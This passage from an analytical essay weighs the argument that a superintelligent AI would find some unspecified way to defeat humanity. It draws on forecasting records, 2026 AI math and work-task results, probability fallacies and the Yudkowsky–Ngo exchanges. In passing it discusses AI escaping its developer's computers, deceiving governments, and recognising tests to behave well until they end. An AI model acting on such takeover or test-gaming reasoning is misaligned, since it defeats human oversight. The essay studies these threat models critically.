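Later writers have rerun the bet over other periods, with mixed results. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's *Luck or Skill?* (2010) applied its terms to ten-year periods from 1900 onwards and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham pointed out in 2011 that if the original bet had run until then, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. Pooley and Tupy's *Luck or Insight?* (2020) measured prices by the hours of work needed to buy the metals. On that measure, Simon would have won about 70 percent of the ten-year periods, because wages have usually grown faster than prices.

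These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine of their years, so the record since 1900 contains only about a dozen separate decades. Coin tosses would correctly predict at least seven out of ten bets on separate decades about 17 percent of the time. Simon won fairly in 1990 on the agreed terms, but the result only modestly supports his general claim.

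Simon and Ehrlich could not agree on the terms of a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon bets on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because the trends measured physical conditions, while his predictions were about human welfare. His objection was fair, but it also applied to the metal prices in the first bet, such as the price of tungsten. When a claim has no fixed goal, each side tends to propose a test that it expects to win.

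If people discovered the plan of an AI in conflict with humanity, they would try to stop it. Metal buyers face no such opposition, since copper does not become scarcer when somebody invents optical fibre. Simon's prediction also relied on millions of people who could try different things and fail without much harm, as long as some of them succeeded. Humans looking for defences against an AI would be closer to that position than the AI would. If the wager supports "the AI would find a way", it may also support "people would find a way to stop it".

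### Four thousand open problems

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from one prompt to one AI agent. The model therefore made progress on

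372 / 4,000 ≈ 9.3 percent

of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the figure down further. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of the 4,000. For another 27 percent the model solved special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, which hardly changes the rate. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

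The number of problems the model didn't solve is as informative as the number it did. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems earlier in the year, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many others the company had spent money on without solving. Ten successes could have come from ten attempts or from a thousand, so we need to know about the other cases too, as with Watkins's swannery keeper.

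At a 9 percent success rate, the prediction "the model will find a way to solve this problem" would have been wrong about ten times out of eleven for problems picked at random from the list. The prediction "the model will solve hundreds of these problems, though I can't say which" would have been right, and almost no one would have believed it two years earlier. Human experts had failed to solve any of them, so solving even one in eleven is an extraordinary result. But the claim that an AI would find a way to defeat humanity is more like the first prediction, because it concerns one particular goal.

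A failure on this list may also be short-lived. One paper in the release proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of primes, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all its nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Leech and colleagues note that this result took more than OpenAI's standard procedure and still fell well short of the hypothesis. By late November, AI had helped to produce the machine-verified proof of the full hypothesis that VentureBeat described. A forecast that treated the October result as the limit of what AI could do would have been wrong within two months.

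An agent that fails most of the time can succeed more easily in mathematics than in most fields. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the failed attempts wasted only computing time. Suppose 9 percent of an agent's plans would work. If it can check each plan before acting, it will soon find one that works. A plan to deceive a government is more like one that can be tested only by trying it. The agent's first such plan would have a 9 percent chance of working, and a failure might alert its opponents before it could try a second.

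Marcus (2026) argues in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI published so little about its procedure that we have "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math". He thinks the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or might depend on having a checker like Lean to learn from. Scores for OpenAI's released models provide some evidence. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports results from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its ability is uneven but not confined to mathematics. However, programs are also fairly easy to check, so these scores don't answer Marcus's question about fields where checking is hard.

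### Forecasts of progress and trials at work

Many people have made forecasts about AI that are precise enough to score. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

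Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He also expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

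A critic who said in 2024 that AI would not find a way to solve such problems, because nobody could describe how it would, would have been badly wrong. Todd's results are good evidence that experts' sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to what AI will soon be able to do. But they don't amount to many independent trials. Todd explains that progress sped up after 2024 and that forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so one shared mistake about the trend could make a whole set of forecasts too slow.

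Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right to expect no large effects from AI on economic output or employment by now. AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on the world, which matters for the execution premise.

Epoch AI studied this gap by testing models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. It also gives several reasons why ordinary benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, their makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do, and companies sometimes train their models for the test.

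A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's combined index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

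That last weakness matters for the discovery premise, because an agent that cannot tell its own mediocre plan from a better one will not reliably choose the better one, even if it has thought of both. But an AI whose work falls short of Epoch's standards might still do harm, since a fraudulent message doesn't have to be as good as a research article. The tasks also had no opponent. The best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so the November result may soon be out of date.

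### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect any of these results to show how a superintelligence would behave. They think tests on systems too weak to kill everyone cannot establish that a method of control will work on a system strong enough to do so.

Given the same means, a stronger agent can usually do whatever a weaker one can, and it may succeed where the weaker one fails. A lock that defeats a beginner, for example, might not stop a professional burglar. Trials with weaker AIs can therefore show that a defence is bad, but they cannot show that it is good enough to stop a stronger AI. A stronger AI may also differ in more than ability. It might recognise a test, for example, and behave well until the test was over.

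A series of results is more informative than a single failure because it can show a trend. If AI systems kept improving at mathematics and programming while their success against a fixed set of defences stayed the same for years, that would suggest a limit that greater skill doesn't overcome. If their success kept rising, it would be unwise to rely on the defences that had held so far.

The direction of progress is easy to misread. Todd says that one of his mistakes was treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equal to a rise from 10 to 12, when on the curve AI progress has followed, it is equal to a rise from 10 to 20. Suppose a score goes from 2 to 4 percent in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 12 percent after another two years. Someone who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 64 percent. Both predictions fit the first two scores equally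 well, though the doubling must stop before the score reaches 100 percent.

Even a well-founded trend supports predictions only about the task it measures. The Elo formula can predict results between players 800 points apart because both are still playing chess, and a trend in FrontierMath scores can help predict later FrontierMath scores. Nobody has comparable data on conflicts between AI and humanity, only on some of the skills an AI might use in one.

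This limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can conclude from today's systems, as well as what their critics can. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly argue that even if so much changes between today's systems and a superintelligence that today's failures tell us little, today's successes still tell us something, because success carries over from weaker agents to stronger ones in a way that failure does not. But it carries over only within the same task. We can be sure that a superintelligence would beat us at chess and prove theorems that we cannot, and still not know whether it could take control of a country whose government was trying to stop it.

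## How to add up plans that nobody has named

There is no record of conflicts between AI and humanity, so people often judge an AI's chances by going through particular plans, such as releasing a pandemic or shutting down power grids. A critic who finds each plan implausible may conclude that the AI would lose. Defenders reply that "some plan works" is at least as probable as "this plan works", because it is true if the named plan works and may be true even if that plan fails.

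The reply is correct. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls the principle behind it the extension rule: an event that includes every case of another is at least as probable. Two dice can total 10 in three ways, for example, so ruling out a double five still leaves two. But the rule gives only a minimum. If the most promising plan has a 2 percent chance of working, the chance that some plan works is at least 2 percent, but it could be 3 percent or 90.

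### A hundred routes at 1 percent each

Suppose there are n routes to the goal, each with a probability p of working, and that they are independent, so that learning whether one works tells you nothing about the others. Each route fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 routes at 1 percent each, this is

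1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

A critic could be right that each of the 100 routes on the list would almost certainly fail, and there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them works. If the critic conclusively refuted ten of them, there would still be a 60 percent chance that at least one of the other 90 works.

The result depends heavily on p. If each route has one chance in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the total is only about 1 percent. Few people can tell whether a vaguely described plan has the higher probability or the lower one, since both feel "very unlikely".

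The 63 percent is also only the chance that the list contains a working route, not the chance that the AI would identify it.

### Routes that fail together

Real plans are rarely independent. Many of the routes people suggest for an AI would require it to prepare unnoticed for months and to keep running on computers that people could switch off. If there is a 90 percent chance that one such shared obstacle blocks every route, the chance that some route works is at most 10 percent, however many routes anyone lists.

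Each route can still have a 1 percent chance, as before. If the obstacle is absent, which has a probability of 10 percent, let each route work with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The probability for a single route is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, but the chance that at least one works is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9^100) ≈ 0.1

Knowing the probability of each route separately is therefore not enough to work out the total. It can be almost anything.

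| How 100 routes at 1 percent each are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| They all work or all fail together | 1% |
| A common obstacle has a 90 percent chance of blocking them all | 10% |
| They are independent | 63% |
| Exactly one of them works, and each is equally likely to be the one | 100% |

The relation between the routes also affects how much a critic achieves by refuting some of them. Suppose a critic shows that 20 of the 100 routes would fail. If the routes are independent, the chance that one of the others works is still 55 percent. In the common-obstacle example, it drops from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent, because 20 failures are strong evidence that the obstacle exists. So a critic who shows that 20 plans fail for the same reason has a much better argument than one who finds a different mistake in each.

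Defences can fail together, just as one obstacle could block every route on a list of 100. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling its core. Their electrical control cables ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems. If each system had a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all five would have been one in ten billion. Someone who thinks an AI must get past five separate safeguards should therefore ask whether one weakness could disable several of them.

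The argument from many routes therefore depends on how likely the routes are to fail together. A longer list makes the conclusion more likely only if the new routes avoid the obstacles that would stop the old ones.

### The missing branches

Someone who doubts every named plan still has to decide how probable the unnamed ones are, and experiments suggest that people tend to underestimate that probability. Engineers often analyse a complex system with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), studied whether people notice missing branches.

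Their diagram showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version with three of the named branches removed, so they should have moved the share of those branches to "all other problems". The table compares the share they gave to "all other problems" with the total that people who saw the full diagram gave to that branch and the three removed ones.

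| Participants | Causes removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, but they still gave the missing causes only about half the probability they should have. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people thought the cause it represented was more important.

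These participants may have forgotten the missing causes, trusted the experimenters to list the main ones, or been unsure which causes belonged to which branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994) consider all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs when there is nothing to forget. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that the patient would die in hospital, die later but within a year, live one to ten years, or live more than ten years. Exactly one must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100 percent. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164. Whichever outcome the doctors were asked about,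 they gave too little probability to the other three.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains such results by supposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. A person feels some amount of support, s, for each description, and judges the probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A as

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

"Unpacking" a description into specific possibilities usually increases the support people feel for it. Suppose a listener feels 4 units of support for "the AI finds a way to win" and 6 for "people find a way to stop it". The listener will give the AI a 4/10, or 40 percent, chance of winning. A defender then lists ways the AI might raise money, break into computers and recruit helpers, and support for the AI's side rises to 9. The listener now gives the AI a 9/15, or 60 percent, chance, but may have learned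 nothing new. If a critic then lists ways to detect the AI, cut off its money and shut down its computers, and support for the human side rises to 13.5, the AI's judged chance returns to 40 percent.

This error can therefore favour either side. A critic who examines ten named plans and adds a little for "anything else" will probably add too little, and so underestimate the AI. A defender who describes the AI's options in detail but treats human resistance as a single item will probably overestimate the AI. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, which seems like good advice here too.

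The effect can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, and told them that many diagnoses were possible. Twenty percent recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as an example, compared with 32 percent when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

Support theory's claim that people's estimates should add up to 100 percent when there are only two possibilities is less secure. Redelmeier and colleagues found a total close to that when they asked some medical students for the heart attack patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay (78 percent) and others for his chance of dying (21 percent). But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 100 percent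 or less than 100 percent. We therefore can't assume that people's estimates for "the AI wins" and "the AI doesn't win" will be consistent.

### Detailed stories

People also tend to judge a detailed story more probable than the broader claim that contains it. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, but 85 percent of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy.

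Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the dispute about AI. In 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and the average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. Despite the extra condition, the average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. Similarly, students gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood (3.1 percent) than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause (2.2 percent).

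Such results show that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but not which one. Mentioning an invasion may have made forecasters overestimate its probability, or those who considered only the suspension of relations may have given too low an estimate because they didn't think of an invasion.

Both mistakes can occur in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable may seem more probable than it is because each step leads naturally to the next, while "the AI would find some way" may seem less probable than it is because it brings no picture to mind. A reader who finds the Sable story more believable than the general claim has made the same mistake as the students, because if the story came true, the general claim would be true too. The details can make the general claim easier to understand and may point to a route the reader had missed, but adding them to a prediction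 can never make it more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman add that judging probabilities by telling stories makes success look more likely than it is. A story of success follows one sequence of likely steps, but even a careful plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has only about a 35 percent chance of success. A reader who finds every step likely may not notice that the plan will probably fail. This error makes a named plan look better than it is, which helps defenders who argue from stories.

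Simply talking about an improbable danger may have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues suggest that it can make the danger easier to imagine, and therefore seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. They give the example of scientists in the 1970s who publicly raised the remote risk that genetic research would release dangerous organisms. The scarier the scenario, the more publicity it received, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

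The conjunction fallacy has been replicated, but its size depends on how researchers ask the question. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people about 100 people like Linda. Those asked how many were bank tellers said about 10 on average, while those asked how many were both bank tellers and feminists said about 19. The effect disappeared with another character, James. People expected about 18 out of 100 to be Republicans and fewer, about 15, to be both Republicans and artists.

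Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, review earlier studies in which 87 percent of people made the mistake when they ranked statements about a person, 22 percent when they estimated frequencies, and as few as 9 percent when they were given poker chips and known probabilities. In their own experiments, asking adults to think aloud reduced the mistakes about people but not those about poker chips. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports another series of experiments, in which participants made far fewer mistakes when they had a small incentive to answer correctly, and fewer still when they could consult one or two others.

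Someone who checks whether one claim contains the other can therefore often avoid the mistake. These experiments are a good reason to compare the Sable story directly with the general claim, but they don't show how much to correct anyone's estimate.

### Multiplying doubtful steps

Critics often break the danger into steps, give each a probability and multiply. Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or a little under 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed the first four stages, the same method gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

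Yudkowsky sees three ways to go wrong when multiplying the probabilities of an event's stages. Each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much those earlier events would change their minds. They also forget that there may be ways to reach the result without passing through every stage. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by adding stages. Ten stages at 80 percent each give an overall probability of 11 percent, but if the right figure for each was 98 percent, the result should have been 82 percent.

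Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives a more careful account of what Silver got wrong. Giving Trump a low chance in advance may have been reasonable, since his success surprised many people. Silver more likely erred in thinking that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples of how people used the method before anyone called it a fallacy. Several commenters agreed that the name was misleading, since multiplying conditional probabilities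 is correct and only mistakes in doing so are fallacious. One recalled that the best forecasters in a tournament had used the method all the time.

Another commenter showed why the mistakes are still hard to avoid. Jeff Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the later steps more likely to succeed. Adjusting about 30 estimates in this way is very difficult.

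The premises of the unspecified-plan argument are steps of this kind. Someone who gives existence, discovery and execution 50 percent each and multiplies gets 12.5 percent. But suppose there is an even chance that the world is full of weaknesses an AI could exploit. If it is, each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each premise still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three are true is

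0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 ≈ 0.37

This is nearly three times the critic's figure. The steps of an argument are more likely to all succeed if they share a cause, and the routes are more likely to all fail if they share an obstacle. Assuming independence therefore makes the AI look too weak when a critic multiplies steps, and too strong when a defender adds up routes.

The defender's formula is also a multiple-stage argument. The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that humanity survives the first route, the second, and so on through the list. With 100 routes at 1 percent each, humanity must pass 100 stages, each with a probability of 99 percent, and has a 37 percent chance of passing them all. Yudkowsky's warnings apply to this calculation as much as to Silver's. If humanity has blocked 50 of the routes, people may have found a good general defence, which would make the next route less likely to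 work than it seemed at the start.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* makes a similar charge against people who argue that methods of controlling AI will fail because so many things will change once AI becomes dangerous. If two dozen things change, and the chance of avoiding a fatal error is 95 percent for each, multiplying gives a 29 percent chance of avoiding them all. A 90 percent chance overall would require about 99.6 percent for each, which sounds overconfident. The figures may sound extreme only because someone has divided one question into 24 closely related parts.

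### The catch-all

Even someone who avoided all these mistakes would have to choose a probability for the plans that nobody has named. Philosophers call a hypothesis such as "something else, which nobody has thought of" a catch-all. A list of possibilities is incomplete without one, but because a catch-all describes nothing specific, we can't work out from it what to expect.

Tversky and Kahneman point out that probability theory constrains how the probabilities of uncertain events relate to one another but mostly doesn't determine what each probability is. If there is a 5 percent chance that at least one of the named plans works, the chance that some plan works, named or not, must be at least 5 percent. The theory doesn't determine how much to add for the plans nobody has named.

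New evidence makes the difficulty greater. Suppose that for a year no AI escapes from its developer's computers. To use Bayes' rule, one needs to know how probable a quiet year would be if a winning plan exists that nobody has thought of. A quiet year is evidence against a plan that requires an early escape, but it is what one would expect if the plan requires years of patient cooperation. No rule gives the probability of an outcome under a hypothesis that nobody has stated, so people can only guess.

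Sometimes a record of past cases makes the guess unnecessary, as with aeroplane crashes. Slovic and colleagues report that about one dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. That figure would have been a useful check for the engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976. They were certain that they had solved the problems that arose during construction.

Without such records, experts may know that they have left something out but not how much it matters. A committee that reviewed a large American study of nuclear reactor accidents was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but added, "We cannot say by how much." People who estimate an AI's chances have the same problem. The experiments on fault trees suggest that the first figure that comes to mind for "some other plan" is probably too low, but Fischhoff and colleagues could calculate the correction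 for cars only because other participants had seen the complete diagram, and nobody has a complete diagram of the ways an AI might win. Two people could agree about every named plan and every known obstacle, and one could still give the catch-all 1 percent and the other 50 percent without either breaking a law of probability.

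## Whether the mechanism must be known

Anyone who assigns a high probability to unspecified plans expects a result without knowing what would cause it. In the early 1980s the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster argued over whether an explanation can be good when its mechanism is unknown. Both had long worked on Marxism, and neither was writing about AI.

### The giraffe's neck

They disagreed about functional explanations, which explain something by its effects. A Marxist might say, for example, that a society has its economic system because that system helps technology develop. This seems to put the effect before its cause. Cohen answered that the explanation is the system's tendency to help technology, and a system can have that tendency before anyone adopts it.

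Cohen also separated why something exists from how it came about. University of Wisconsin's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of students' comments on the dispute with their teacher's replies, quotes his example of the giraffe. One can correctly say that giraffes developed long necks because long necks help them feed, without saying how that usefulness produced the necks. Cohen thought people could have good grounds for saying this before they knew the mechanism. Before Darwin, naturalists had found in one species after another that an animal's body suited its way of life, and they could reasonably conclude that such features existed partly because they were useful. Many naturalists thought God had designed the animals, which was the wrong mechanism if Darwin was right, but they were still right that usefulness helped to explain the features.

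Cohen would test such a claim by looking for parallel cases, both those that fit it and those that don't. Suppose a historian finds that workshops grew into factories in every trade where size made the goods cheaper, and stayed small in every trade where it didn't. By Cohen's standard, she has good grounds to say that factories grew because growth cut costs, even if she doesn't know whether the owners planned it or the small firms went bankrupt.

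Elster replied that without a mechanism the historian can't tell a real link from a coincidence. Suppose the trades where size cut costs were also the ones that used steam engines, and the engines didn't fit into small workshops. The owners would then have needed bigger buildings whether or not they saved money, and the historian's comparison would have given the same result. Until someone shows how individuals' actions produce the result, Elster wrote, grand Marxist claims remain "at the level of speculation".

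He did accept functional explanations in biology, where natural selection connects a feature's usefulness to its survival, and for firms in a competitive market, where profitable habits can spread even if nobody adopted them for profit. He also complained that Marxists could fit their theory to anything. They could explain a government's action as serving individual capitalists, as restraining individual capitalists for the good of their class, or as going against the class to make the whole system look legitimate, so no action could count against the theory.

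Cohen seems right that we can have evidence for a link before we know the mechanism. But his method needs many cases to compare, including some that distinguish the proposed explanation from its rivals. Naturalists had thousands of species, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence try to defeat humanity. So his defence of explanations without mechanisms supports the unspecified-plan argument less than it might seem to.

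Elster's objection doesn't fit the argument perfectly either. He distinguished functional explanations from intentional ones, in which somebody acts because of the effects they expect. If an AI chooses the action with the best expected results, we know in outline how its goal influences what it does, but not how its actions would defeat anybody.

In replies recorded in the notes from the University of Wisconsin, the teacher points out another difference. Natural selection works without anyone foreseeing the results, but a planner has to anticipate them correctly. Evolution could produce the giraffe through the early deaths of countless animals. An AI planning an attack can't risk many failures that its opponents would notice, so it matters how much it could learn without trying things out.

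### Rejecting a machine without finding its flaw

Inventors have often designed wheels with weights on hinged arms. The weights swing outwards on the side that is going down, pull harder there, and so appear to keep the wheel turning for ever. A physicist can reject the design without finding the flaw, because the machine would violate the conservation of energy. (The flaw is that more weights hang on the other side at any moment.)

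Yudkowsky has compared his critics to inventors of perpetual motion machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a book review* describes his view that if someone refutes one scheme for controlling a superintelligence, its inventors will adjust it and try again. He wants them to see why all such schemes fail. To support this, he needs a general principle that rules them all out, as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion.

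His candidate is a theory that capable agents value some outcomes more than others, estimate how likely each is, and use both to choose what to do. Economists call this maximising expected utility. A summary of his view by MIRI, the institute where he works, compares a capable agent's plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. A plan that can hit such a target has to correct for whatever pushes it off course, including human attempts to switch the agent off.

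In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky why anyone should trust this theory so much. Ngo wanted successful advance predictions, meaning things the theory had implied before people observed them. Yudkowsky answered that its predictions mostly coincide with what people already know. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone who wants money from making it, they will look for a way that the regulation doesn't cover.

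Yudkowsky thought evolutionary psychology suffered from the same problem. It predicts that humans will enjoy sex, but this impresses nobody because everybody already knew it. He argued that organisms could have enjoyed something else instead, such as rolling down hills.

Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that he knew of almost no reliable protection against this except falsifiable predictions. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that we have already seen what both can do. He said that anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will still make predictions about AI, but will base them on some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself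 to a man lost in a forest without a map who still tries to work out which way is north.

He also said that he was less sure about AI than a physicist is about energy. He told Ngo that if the question were about thermodynamics, he would simply say, "Oh, that's a perpetual motion machine. You can't build one of those." About AI, he says how things look to him and adds that people should watch for a "miracle", meaning a helpful surprise. The perpetual-motion machine therefore illustrates the kind of argument he is making, but he doesn't claim the same certainty for it.

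The example of the regulation is a small-scale unspecified-plan argument. When people look for ways round regulations, some find one, some get caught, and others give up and do something else. These cases are good evidence that agents pursue goals. But they give no reason to prefer the claim that "a capable enough agent always finds a way" over the weaker claim that "capable agents often find a way", which explains them at least as well.

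### Neptune and bacteria

Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the argument in public comments, which *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) reproduces. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity was a claim about the world, and long after Newton's death it led astronomers to Neptune. Nobody demands a discovery like that from probability theory or calculus, because these are tools for reasoning. Yudkowsky said the right question is how we know that the real thing we care about is close enough to the abstraction.

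Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. He compared it with the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. If Soros said his theory predicted some event, an outsider couldn't check whether the theory really predicted it. Ngo said a full explanation of Yudkowsky's theory would be even better than predictions, but Yudkowsky had found it very hard to explain. Ngo therefore asked for predictions to tell whether the idea was precise or just a suggestive metaphor. People ask others to bet for much the same reason.

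It seems fair to ask for successful predictions, because "future AI systems will behave much like ideal agents" is a claim about the world, not a piece of mathematics like calculus, which can be trusted without them.

A reader of the exchange offered the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. Many bacteria can turn one nutrient into another and back. Doing both at once would waste energy, so a bacterium that uses its resources well should suppress whichever direction it doesn't currently need. For a whole network of reactions, it should be possible to give every substance in the cell a value, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The reader hadn't seen data on whether this holds. Ngo welcomed the example and wanted more like it. Confirming the prediction would show that the theory applies beyond human choices, but not that an AI could overcome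 opponents trying to stop it.

Ngo also gave an example of a theory that had been less useful than it looked. Yudkowsky's early writings emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, becomes more capable, and so gets better at redesigning itself. AI then advanced quickly by a different route, as companies trained neural networks with more and more computing power. Yudkowsky said his theory had been about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that a forecast based on such a theory has a hidden premise that nothing else will make the theory matter less. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should state this premise openly.

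An argument about what ideal agents do has the same premise. It may be valid, but the AI systems companies build may become powerful in ways that make the argument a poor guide to their behaviour.

### Red cars and blue cars

In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether one could predict an AI's abilities without knowing how those abilities work. Ngo thought an AI might become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this underestimated how much different abilities have in common. He argued that nobody could train a system to be excellent at driving red cars without also making it nearly able to drive blue ones. He also argued that people who don't understand what theorem-proving requires will imagine it to be more separate from other abilities, such as manipulating people, than it is.

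Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also mislead people in the opposite direction. If we don't know how several abilities work, we tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears and the parts of the brain that serve them would expect any thinking being to both see and hear.

AI has since helped to produce the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported, and it hasn't taken over the world. This fits what Ngo expected. But Yudkowsky had said that his model didn't rule out a system that was very good at mathematics and otherwise fairly safe. Some of the models that are best at mathematics are also very good at writing software, which fits Yudkowsky's point about cars. Both men can claim some support from these events because neither had said precisely what result would show he was wrong.

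Another of Yudkowsky's remarks shows how much a prediction's wording matters. He told Ngo in September 2021 that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Companies now sell rides in driverless cars. That refutes the original statement but not the revised one, because saying that something would not be surprising does not predict that it will happen. He did better with another forecast from the same conversation, that AI would have little visible effect on economic growth for the time being.

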